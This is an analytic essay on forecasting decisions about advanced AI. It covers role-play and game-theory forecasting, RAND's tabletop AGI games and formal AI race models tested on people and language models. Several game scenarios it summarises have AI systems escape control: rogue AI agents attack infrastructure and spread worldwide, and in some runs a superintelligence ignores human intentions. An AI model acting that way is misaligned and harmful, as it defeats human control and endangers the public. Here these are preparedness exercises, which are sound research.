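The fixed lists of options are a bigger problem. In the football dispute, 88 per cent of the game theorists correctly forecast a strike but split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one. Only "long" counted as correct, so they scored 29 per cent. If the only options had been strike or no strike, they would have scored 88 per cent. Green had five people rate each option's usefulness as a forecast from zero to ten. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. The ranking is therefore the same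 under looser marking, although the raters agreed with one another only modestly.

Somebody also has to write the list of possible decisions. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote it after the conflict was over, when they knew which decision it had to include. A forecaster working on the hospital case wouldn't know that. If the minister eventually took over the company's data centres and nobody had listed that option, every forecast would be wrong.

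The game theorists may not have used much game theory. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first approached took part in 2002. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and he found no evidence that they built formal models. Several others refused because they thought game theory was not meant for predicting particular conflicts. The experiments therefore show that game theorists' quick opinions are no better than students', but they provide little evidence of how well a careful model could do.

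Nearly all the evidence comes from two researchers who favour role-play. Armstrong was so sure that reviewers would reject Green's 2002 paper that, with the editor's permission, he told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if he answered any substantive concerns reasonably. Armstrong then published a favourable assessment of the paper. He disclosed all this and asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. By 2005 Green had found no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since. That is odd for a method that apparently doubles accuracy and needs little more than some students and a room. The results deserve to be taken seriously, but a sceptical team testing the method on twenty new conflicts would add more to the evidence than another hundred simulations of the old ones.

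### Using precedents

A cheaper method makes better use of experts. Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list past cases that resembled a conflict, rate how similar each was, and match its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers. An expert considering the hospital case might list the grounding of an airliner after two crashes, rated seven out of ten for similarity, and the spread of a computer virus, rated four. If only the first ended in a halt, the administrator would probably forecast a halt.

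Forecasts made with these structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time in the eight conflicts, compared with 32 per cent for experts using unaided judgement. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time. That is almost as accurate as simulated interaction, but it depends on good precedents and people who lived through them, and nobody has direct experience of governing during an AI takeoff.

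### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, builds formal models of particular disputes. His original model is a decision simulation in which equations replace the players. It places the possible outcomes of a dispute on a line, and experts supply three numbers for each actor: its position on the line, its power to influence others, and the priority it gives the issue, called salience.

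Scholz, Calbert and Smith's *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model* reproduces the numbers from one of his examples, in which ten European governments disagreed about how many years should pass before emission standards applied to medium-sized cars. Each government's weight is its power multiplied by its salience, so Britain, with a power of 0.16 and a salience of 90, had a weight of 14.4. The governments that wanted four years had a total weight of 24.8, those that wanted seven had 9.3, and those that wanted ten, including Britain, had 33.6. The weighted median, the point that divides the total weight in half, is seven years. It would have been ten if the experts had put Britain's salience at 95.

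The weighted median is only a starting point. For every pair of actors, the model calculates whether A would gain by pressing B to adopt its position. The expected value of a challenge is

S[PU₁ + (1 − P)U₀] + (1 − S)U₁,

where *S* is B's salience, which serves as the probability that B resists, *P* is A's chance of winning if B does resist, and *U*₁ and *U*₀ are the values to A of winning and losing. *P* depends on how much support each side can expect from the other actors. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and *P* is 0.5, a challenge is worth 0.55 when B's salience is 0.9 and 0.9 when it is 0.2. A will therefore tend to press actors who care little about the issue. The actors shift position in response to these challenges, and the calculation repeats until the dispute settles.

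The model is famous for being right about 90 per cent of the time. This figure comes largely from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used the model on many policy questions. A Hoover Institution profile quotes him as saying that the CIA made the forecasts before the events, which is an advantage over Green's mostly retrospective tests. But in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) concedes that the meaning of the 90 per cent figure is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

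A critic pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the critic had ignored the rest of Feder's results. The 90 per cent figure measures only whether forecasts pointed in the right direction. The model hit the exact outcome in about 60 per cent of cases, and the analysts did so only half as often. This is a good reply, and it suggests that 60 per cent is the better figure to quote. Even that figure is not directly comparable with Green's 62 per cent, because the questions were different and Feder's figure has no chance baseline.

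When researchers publicly tested several models on 162 European Union decisions, Bueno de Mesquita's did much worse than it had at the CIA. One of the researchers, Christopher Achen, found that averaging the governments' positions, weighted by power and salience, did at least as well as any of the complex models. Bueno de Mesquita objects that the European Union is unusually cooperative, while his model is about coercion. He has since built a more elaborate model, with a fourth input for how firmly each actor holds to its position. On nine European issues with complete data, the new model's median error was 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.5 for the weighted average. The old model's was 18.5, barely better than the 20 for the weighted median it starts from. However, Bueno de Mesquita ran this test himself, and it covered only those nine issues.

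Outsiders also struggle to check the original model, because his former firm owns the code. Scholz and his colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, had to reconstruct it from three decades of papers with inconsistent notation and several errors. They reproduced his published results adequately, but were concerned about how sensitive the model was to its inputs and whether its rounds of bargaining converged.

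### When the facts change during the talks

Both methods treat the facts of the dispute as fixed. That did little harm in Green's conflicts, because the subject of the dispute, such as the Euphrates for Iraq and Syria, stayed much the same during the negotiations. In the hospital case, the AI might become much more capable between the incident and the minister's decision, which would make the players' briefing out of date. Bueno de Mesquita's model updates the actors' power and positions as they bargain, but an analyst would have to enter the effect of a new AI system by hand.

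Armstrong's advice on running sessions partly addresses this. He suggests about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions of the situation, and more if the results differ. He wanted to catch the effects of wording, but an organiser could use the second description for an AI that improves twice as fast. If the minister orders a halt in four of the first five sessions and one of the second five, the speed of progress probably matters to her decision. It is harder to establish whether real ministers would react the same way, because there are still no resolved outcomes against which to score role-plays about advanced AI, and running more sessions with language-model players would not provide any.

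## Tabletop games about advanced AI

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which people play the roles of decision-makers in a scripted crisis. It looks much like one of Green's role-plays, but organisers usually run it to find out what officials would need in a crisis, not to predict what they would do. RAND has run hundreds of such games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. These games give some idea of how governments might respond to advanced AI, although nobody designed them as forecasts.

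### Two hours in a committee room

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Day After game works. Ten to 16 people, who need no preparation, spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss courses of action drawn up by their fictional staffs, then agree on advice for the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

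Notetakers record the questions central to the discussion, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished had been written beforehand. RAND runs the games on its Infinite Potential platform and publishes the combined notes as after-action reports.

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

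All the players in these games are on the same side. Nobody plays China or an AI company, and RAND's writers decide in advance what the agents do. A Day After game therefore resembles the drug company's board, where roles and group discussion changed decisions even without an opponent, more than it resembles most of Green's role-plays. It may still reveal more than a survey of the same people would. But it can't show how a crisis develops through moves and countermoves, because RAND wrote the second briefing before the players gave their first advice.

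### From LING MAO to sabotage

RAND ran six sessions of a scenario called Cyber Surprise in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the sessions. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built an AI system, LING MAO, that can write code, analyse it and repair its weaknesses. American agencies have long used such weaknesses to access Chinese networks. As LING MAO comes into use, the weaknesses disappear at unprecedented speed, and the agencies lose their access.

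Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. LING MAO might be acting beyond its operators' control, or someone else might be taking advantage of the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. Some wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it was gone, and others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several called the situation "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought that preventing it could justify the risk of retaliation. Yet they had no reliable intelligence on how capable LING MAO was or how far comparable American models had progressed, and they did not know who had launched the attacks.

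The players' reasoning depends heavily on how fast American access disappears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of working today and a 10 per cent chance in a month, and that investigators need the month to identify the attacker. Waiting for them would lower the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If the access were stable, waiting would not reduce that chance, and most of the same players would probably wait. RAND's writers chose the speed, and nobody knows how fast a real system would close the gaps that allow access. The six sessions support at most a conditional forecast that if American access is vanishing within days, some of the president's advisers will urge him to strike first.

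In Robot Insurgency, by comparison, players did learn who was responsible for the attack. Before they knew, they said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response to keep China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw that the United States could hardly do both. Once they learned from the second briefing that rogue agents were responsible, players in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, was vital.

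Whether these players saw China as an enemy or a partner therefore depended on one fact. This finding is more useful to a forecaster than knowing that players in Cyber Surprise were willing to escalate, because it suggests that the policy response to an AI incident will depend on how soon investigators find the cause. Investigators in the game take a week. If real investigators took two months, the president might act on the wrong answer before they finished.

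The players in both scenarios also wanted plans that they believed the government did not have. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reached a similar conclusion from their games about a deadly cyberattack. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson report that American policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Because a different organisation wrote the script for the CSIS games, the agreement is some evidence that officials would have to improvise.

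### The 2026 after-action reports

RAND's more recent reports combine notes from larger sets of games. The table covers the report on loss of control, the report on Europe, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*.

| Subject | Games | Dates | What players concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Institutions need plans for a time when public trust, the economy and control of the technology might all break down |
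| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Europe needs capabilities and playbooks for harm from AI |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses may be too weak against fast-moving influence campaigns, and attribution is too slow |
| Economic disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Jobs could disappear faster than retraining and unemployment schemes can respond, while income tax revenue falls |

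The sets overlap, so adding the counts would give a misleading total. Both 26-game reports draw on the Business and Civil Society scenario, and the loss-of-control set includes a European energy scenario that probably also appears in the European set.

A typical game in the economic set had between ten and 16 players. They included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Players in the societal warfare games included former federal officials, academics, RAND researchers and law students. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games, played with 119 people, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.

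Some of these conclusions repeat what the writers put into the scenarios. In the economic games, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers, but one of the two scenarios is called Economic Crisis, so that worry was to be expected. In the societal warfare games, China stirs up anger about lost jobs and AI safety, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. The players concluded that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, but nobody played that audience, and RAND had written the campaign's success into the scenario.

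Other conclusions came from the players' own difficulties, and these deserve more weight. The economic players could not decide whether to speed up the use of AI to keep pace with China and risk worse unrest at home, or slow down and fall behind. If players who face no election are still undecided after two hours, a real cabinet could easily take months. This suggests that the delay *D* between an AI development and a government's response may be long even when officials understand the problem, although two-hour games can't measure it.

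RAND's method of compiling findings adds another step between what players did and what readers learn. For the economic report, RAND's researchers used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. This is a sensible way to handle a large set of notes, but a summary of common themes tends to omit the one group that did something different, and a forecaster would particularly want to know about that group.

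### Games that keep going

In a Day After game, the players' choices never affect how the technology develops. Some organisers run longer games in which they might.

In RAND's game Tsunami, players lead states as AGI develops and spreads through their societies. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes how these leaders have to deal with economic, military and cultural problems at the same time. One government's response can change another's problem, so Tsunami is closer to Green's method than the Day After games are. RAND presents the game as a way to start working out how AGI might affect geopolitics. In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026, members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing.

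Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a role-play with no set rules, so whoever ran it had to decide how fast AI advanced and what it could do. Its developers wrote a structured version at a workshop in Oxford in 2019, revised it in 2020, moved it online that spring and went back to playing in person in 2022.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games over four years. It reports that races to build AI were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of states.

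These patterns come from the facilitators' experience of 43 games, a large number for this field. Facilitators see far more than any one player does, but they also know which lessons players learn well from the game, and will probably remember the sessions where players learned them. A race in a game can also end in catastrophe only if the rules or the facilitator allow it, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues' report that cooperation prevented disaster is at least partly evidence about the rules. It would have been evidence about people if they had reported that most groups failed to cooperate even after agreeing that they should.

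The AI Futures Project has run its own four-hour exercise, for eight to 14 people, more than 30 times. Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when a superhuman AI coder has been stolen and research is speeding up sharply in both the United States and China. The project says past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

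Most runs end with superintelligence. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. In some, governments hardly react, and power passes to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and not in others. Someone in the room has to decide which, because nobody can yet calculate how a superintelligence would behave.

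These results are a poor basis for estimating the odds of world war. If "a few" means three runs in 30, a tenth of the runs ended in world war, but sampling error alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. That would be the rate for these players in this game, starting from the theft of a superhuman coder, and the exercise does not measure how likely that starting point is.

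The games also don't provide independent support for *AI 2027*, because it drew on earlier exercises. If the games and the scenario both lead to a race between the United States and China, that may be because the same people set them up.

The AI Futures Project's choice of starting date also reflects its forecast that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody automates research engineering, so its players cannot intervene earlier. The idea that decision simulations hold the technology fixed fits RAND's Day After games well, because players have to assume that technology and politics are much as they are today except where the script differs. It fits the AI Futures exercise less well, because AI keeps improving during play, while the organisers have fixed all the decisions that governments made before April 2027.

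### Would real officials do the same?

The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had been senior enough for RAND to count as principals. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, and in another, all 11 were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues do not break down the results by group, so readers cannot tell whether these two groups gave the president different advice.

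The analysts' experience may matter less than one would expect. Green's role-players were mostly students, and they forecast the decisions of managers and governments quite well. But experience is probably more important when players have no opponents to respond to, because they have to rely more on what they already know about how governments work.

RAND has also used its method with serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior policymakers. These policymakers would probably help handle a real AI crisis, so the usual objection to expert role-play is weaker here. Still, they played members of the Cabinet, the people they normally advise. A civil servant knows what her minister has been told and what the ministry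 can do, but she may not know which Cabinet colleagues are her minister's rivals.

Even the right people may behave differently when nothing is at stake. A player may be more willing to recommend sabotaging a Chinese AI system because they won't face China's response. Having former colleagues and a notetaker in the room could instead make players too cautious. Forecasters can't simply adjust the results for these effects because it is hard to tell which is larger.

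The facilitator also influences the game. In the Day After games, he chairs the meeting and draws out the discussion, and the players choose among courses of action that RAND has drafted. Asking "What should we hit?" starts a different conversation from asking "What do we need to know first?" A good facilitator avoids leading questions but still has to decide when to move on and which quiet player to call on.

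Organisers could measure some of these effects by changing one thing at a time. Booth and Reddie use wargames this way in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026), as experiments that produce large sets of data. History is a poor guide to deterrence because when a country doesn't attack, nobody can tell whether a threat stopped it or it never meant to. In a game, researchers can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change her mind.

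RAND could test the escalation in Cyber Surprise in the same way, by randomly assigning groups to a briefing in which American access disappears within days or to one in which it lasts for a year. If 70 per cent of groups would recommend sabotage under the first briefing and 40 per cent under the second, RAND would need about 40 groups per briefing for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By the autumn of 2025 it had run 52 games across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. It had also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is reasonable in a workshop but makes the runs harder to compare.

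### Preparedness instead of prediction

RAND's answer to most of this is that, in the words of its own Rich Girven, "the goal is not prediction but preparedness." Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to rely mainly on policy made in advance, and that American policy will more likely develop through crises. The games are meant to identify beforehand what officials will wish they had in a crisis. RAND spreads its games widely for the same reason, since a new kind of player may think of something that everyone else missed.

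Tabletop games can reveal gaps in a government's preparations. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines and networks, but found that they didn't know which ones those were, whether the government could shut them down, or how to reach the companies that run them. The US government can look into these questions now, without waiting for an attack or believing that one is likely. It also doesn't matter much whether the players resembled real officials, because even a junior analyst can usefully point out that rogue AI may have compromised the phones needed to coordinate the response.

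The notetakers were looking for missing capabilities and plans, and they recorded both the ones players asked for and the ones the discussion only implied. Almost any group that finished a game would have produced a list of gaps, so the existence of the list is not evidence that the government is badly prepared, and somebody has to check each item.

Preparedness also needs some forecasting. Robot Insurgency alone produced seven capabilities and five playbooks, and no government will pay for everything the scenarios suggest. RAND plans to look for measures that would help in several scenarios, and players have already named a few "no-regret" options that make sense whoever launched the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. This is close to a search for a robust policy. But the scenarios are all crises, so they leave out the future in which AI causes no crisis and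 a country regrets spending heavily on shutdown switches. Officials still need at least a rough idea of how likely these crises are to decide how much to spend.

Even with this reply, the objection mostly stands for a reader who wants to know what governments will do. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised a given subject, but not what each group recommended, so their results can't be scored against a real decision. The games do support a modest forecast of the argument inside a government. In an AI crisis of unclear origin, officials will probably begin by asking who did it and whether more attacks are coming, disagree about China, and find that they have no plan ready. In the hospital case, the health minister's analyst could learn from a game which facts would change the minister's mind, but not how likely she is to order a halt.

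The games could also improve other forecasts. Green's method needs a list of possible decisions, and open discussion among former officials is a good way to lengthen it. Other groups could then act out the conflict, with players representing the company and the rival government, and record which decision they reach.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a game that begins with China announcing a $200 billion effort to build AGI within 12 months and an American company claiming that it already has. According to Girven, common themes across six runs included the need for a credible way to verify technical claims and the need to act quickly. Because all six runs used that scenario, they cannot show whether a longer deadline would have changed the players' advice. Testing that would require runs with different speeds of AI progress.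 The American company asks Washington for immediate support, but nobody plays the company, so the players never learn how it would respond to a refusal.

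## A race between AI companies played by theory, people and language models

In a tabletop game about an AI race, the organisers decide how much a company gains by cutting corners on safety. In a formal race model, that gain is a number, so anyone can calculate what each company should do and check whether players do it. Researchers have analysed one such race mathematically and run it with paid volunteers and language models as players.

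### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (This is a different Armstrong from the one who studied role-play.) Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

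Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than seeing a rival win. But the team also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because it wins one time in *n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* is 2 and enmity *e* is 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

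This race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With the same numbers and two teams, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader has more reason to cut safety if it knows a rival is close behind.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the companies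 race, and if it is high, they hold back. In between, either pattern can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone.

The two models reach different conclusions because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and react. This second assumption is more realistic, because real AI companies release several AI models a year.

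In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies prefer restraint only when the risk of disaster is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits grow by 40 per cent a year if both companies race and by 20 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. With a constant hazard, restraint is more profitable only if the hazard exceeds 0.2 a year, or about an 18 per cent annual chance of disaster. The companies count only their own lost profits, so the public would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

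Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add that in a large enough market, firms race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that a race with more firms is more dangerous, because dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

### Nine rounds and a prize of 100

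Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a game simple enough for volunteers to play in 20 minutes. The game derives from a race that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) analysed in *To regulate or not*. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development, and they see each other's choice only after both have decided. The table gives a company's payoff for the round.

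| Company's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development earns a company more in each round, whatever its rival does, and moves it 1.5 steps forward instead of one. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps wins 100, and tied companies get 50 each.

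At the end of the race, a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is *p*, the maximum risk, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development. A company that loses faces no setback, however often it chose unsafe development.

Two companies that always choose safe development each earn 50 + 9 × 1, or 59. If one always chooses unsafe development, it wins and has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4), or 121.6(1 − p), while its safe rival gets 9 × 0.6, or 5.4. If both always choose unsafe development, each has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2), or 68(1 − p). Fernández Domingos and Han tested three values of *p*.

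| Expected total for a company that is | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

A company facing a safe rival gains by becoming unsafe only if *p* is below about 0.515. A company facing an unsafe rival gains by becoming safe only if *p* is above about 0.921. So if these are the only two strategies, it is stable at both 0.6 and 0.9 for both companies to be safe or for both to be unsafe. At 0.6, each company's expected payoff is 32 lower when both are unsafe than when both are safe, but neither gains by becoming safe alone.

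The two higher risk levels still differ in how sure a company must be of its rival before it should choose safety. At 0.6, a company that must pick one strategy for the whole race should pick safety only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 0.9, it needs to be only 3 per cent sure. If people weighed the payoffs in this way, they should play much more safely at 0.9 than at 0.6.

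### Companies that copy each other

Real companies can respond to what a rival has just done, so Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice. One starts safe and the other starts unsafe.

The unsafe starter beats a company that is always safe at all three risk levels. It chooses unsafe development once, then copies its rival's safe choices and wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with *p* at 0.9, its risk of a setback is 10 per cent, and its expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. So mutual safety can last only if the safe company is ready to retaliate.

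At 0.9, mutual racing is in turn unstable, because a company does better by switching to the safe starter's strategy. Against a company that is always unsafe, the safe starter is safe once and unsafe afterwards, so it finishes half a step behind and loses the race. It still keeps about 16.6 in nine rounds, while a company that ties by racing expects 6.8. Coming second is better than winning because the loser never suffers a setback. Exempting the loser is odd for an AI race, since a careless company could have a serious accident while in second place, and an accident at the leading company could harm everyone.

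Fernández Domingos and Han predicted which strategies would spread by simulating a population whose members tend to copy others who earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random. Unconditional racing dominates at 0.1, the unsafe starter at 0.6 and the safe starter at 0.9. With strong imitation, the predicted share of unsafe choices is 99.2 per cent at 0.1, 98.0 per cent at 0.6 and 1.9 per cent at 0.9.

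### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 passed a comprehension test and completed the experiment. Each took the role of a company and competed against another participant for a prize worth £2.

Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered a comparison between maximum risks of 0.6 and 0.9, and they found no clear difference. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 55.8 per cent of the time at 0.6 and 56.4 per cent at 0.9, whereas the theory predicted they would choose it nearly always at 0.6 and nearly never at 0.9. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played either.

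The researchers then added the 0.1 condition, in which 64 per cent of choices were unsafe, significantly more than in the other two conditions. But the groups also differed in makeup. Because the researchers ran the conditions months apart, South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players at 0.1 and 23 per cent at 0.6. The risk level no longer had a significant effect in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex.

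A version of the evolutionary model does fit these results, but only if imitation is very weak. A member who could earn 50 more by copying another would do so just 62 per cent of the time. With that much noise, the model will always predict a mix of safe and unsafe choices at every risk level, so the fit is little evidence of why people chose as they did.

The researchers found the more interesting results in exploratory analyses, after the planned comparison had failed. These results suggest path dependence, in which early choices affect the later course of the race. The odds that a participant chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a participant who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of choosing it, that raises the chance to about 70 per cent. Participants whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

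A rival's choice plausibly influences a player's own, since people often reciprocate in repeated games, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the coefficient for the rival's choice fell from 0.64 to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were reckless throughout, although copying could itself have made those pairs reckless.

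The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p-value 0.048) and not significant in another (0.113). Among participants who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. The experiment doesn't establish that "falling behind drives unsafe development", but that is a reasonable hypothesis for the next one.

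The experiment compares a theory with people's choices, but nobody has yet compared those choices with the decisions of AI companies. A company's chief executive answers to a board, a safety team and regulators, and would lose far more than the £2 at stake in the experiment. Green's students forecast real decisions reasonably well from role descriptions, but those descriptions contained the facts of a particular dispute, whereas the participants in this experiment knew only the payoffs.

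### An audit before the game

Language-model players could play thousands of these races cheaply, provided they understand the game. To audit this understanding, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the rules and the state of play, and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
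| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

For example, a player that has made four safe choices and two unsafe ones has moved seven steps, and another unsafe choice would take it to 8.5. Qwen could usually recall the step sizes but often failed to work out such totals. When Pham and colleagues gave it a calculator's result, its overall accuracy on the audit rose from 52.1 to 75.6 per cent.

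The models' poor tracking of the game's state is less serious than their failure to calculate expected payoffs, because the prompt during a race includes the current state. A player that can't calculate expected payoffs is probably not weighing the prize against the setback. Many people might fail the same question, though. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test, but they did not take Pham and colleagues' audit.

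Qwen's choices also changed with how the game was presented. Adding a card that listed the immediate consequences of each choice, all of which followed from the rules, raised the share of unsafe choices from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Pham and colleagues also presented the same rules through eight different stories. In the technology story, Qwen never chose unsafe development at any risk level, while in others it chose it up to about a third of the time.

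In those races, the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe". Six stories produced different play from a plain description of the game when P meant safe, by as much as 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant safe. Which letter meant safe should not matter to a player that understood the game. However, Pham and colleagues switched the letters between alternate repetitions, so they can't fully separate the effect of the letters from other differences between runs. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time.

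Pham and colleagues compared people with seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but reported audit results only for Qwen. The stronger models may well track the race much better, but without their audit results, readers can't tell whether their cautious choices came from weighing the risk or from reacting to the word "safe".

### Similar averages and different rules

Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of 420 sequences of play by the seven models with the first five rounds played by 340 people. The share of unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 56 per cent for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

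The next table gives the share of unsafe choices at each risk level for the theory, for people after the first round, and for the five models with published breakdowns.

| Player | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary theory | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
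| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Judging by averages alone, GPT-5.4-nano would be the best cheap substitute for people, since it is within about seven percentage points of them at every risk level, but its choices seem to depend on different factors. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts, including the risk level and the gap between the companies. One of these, the rival's previous choice, accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

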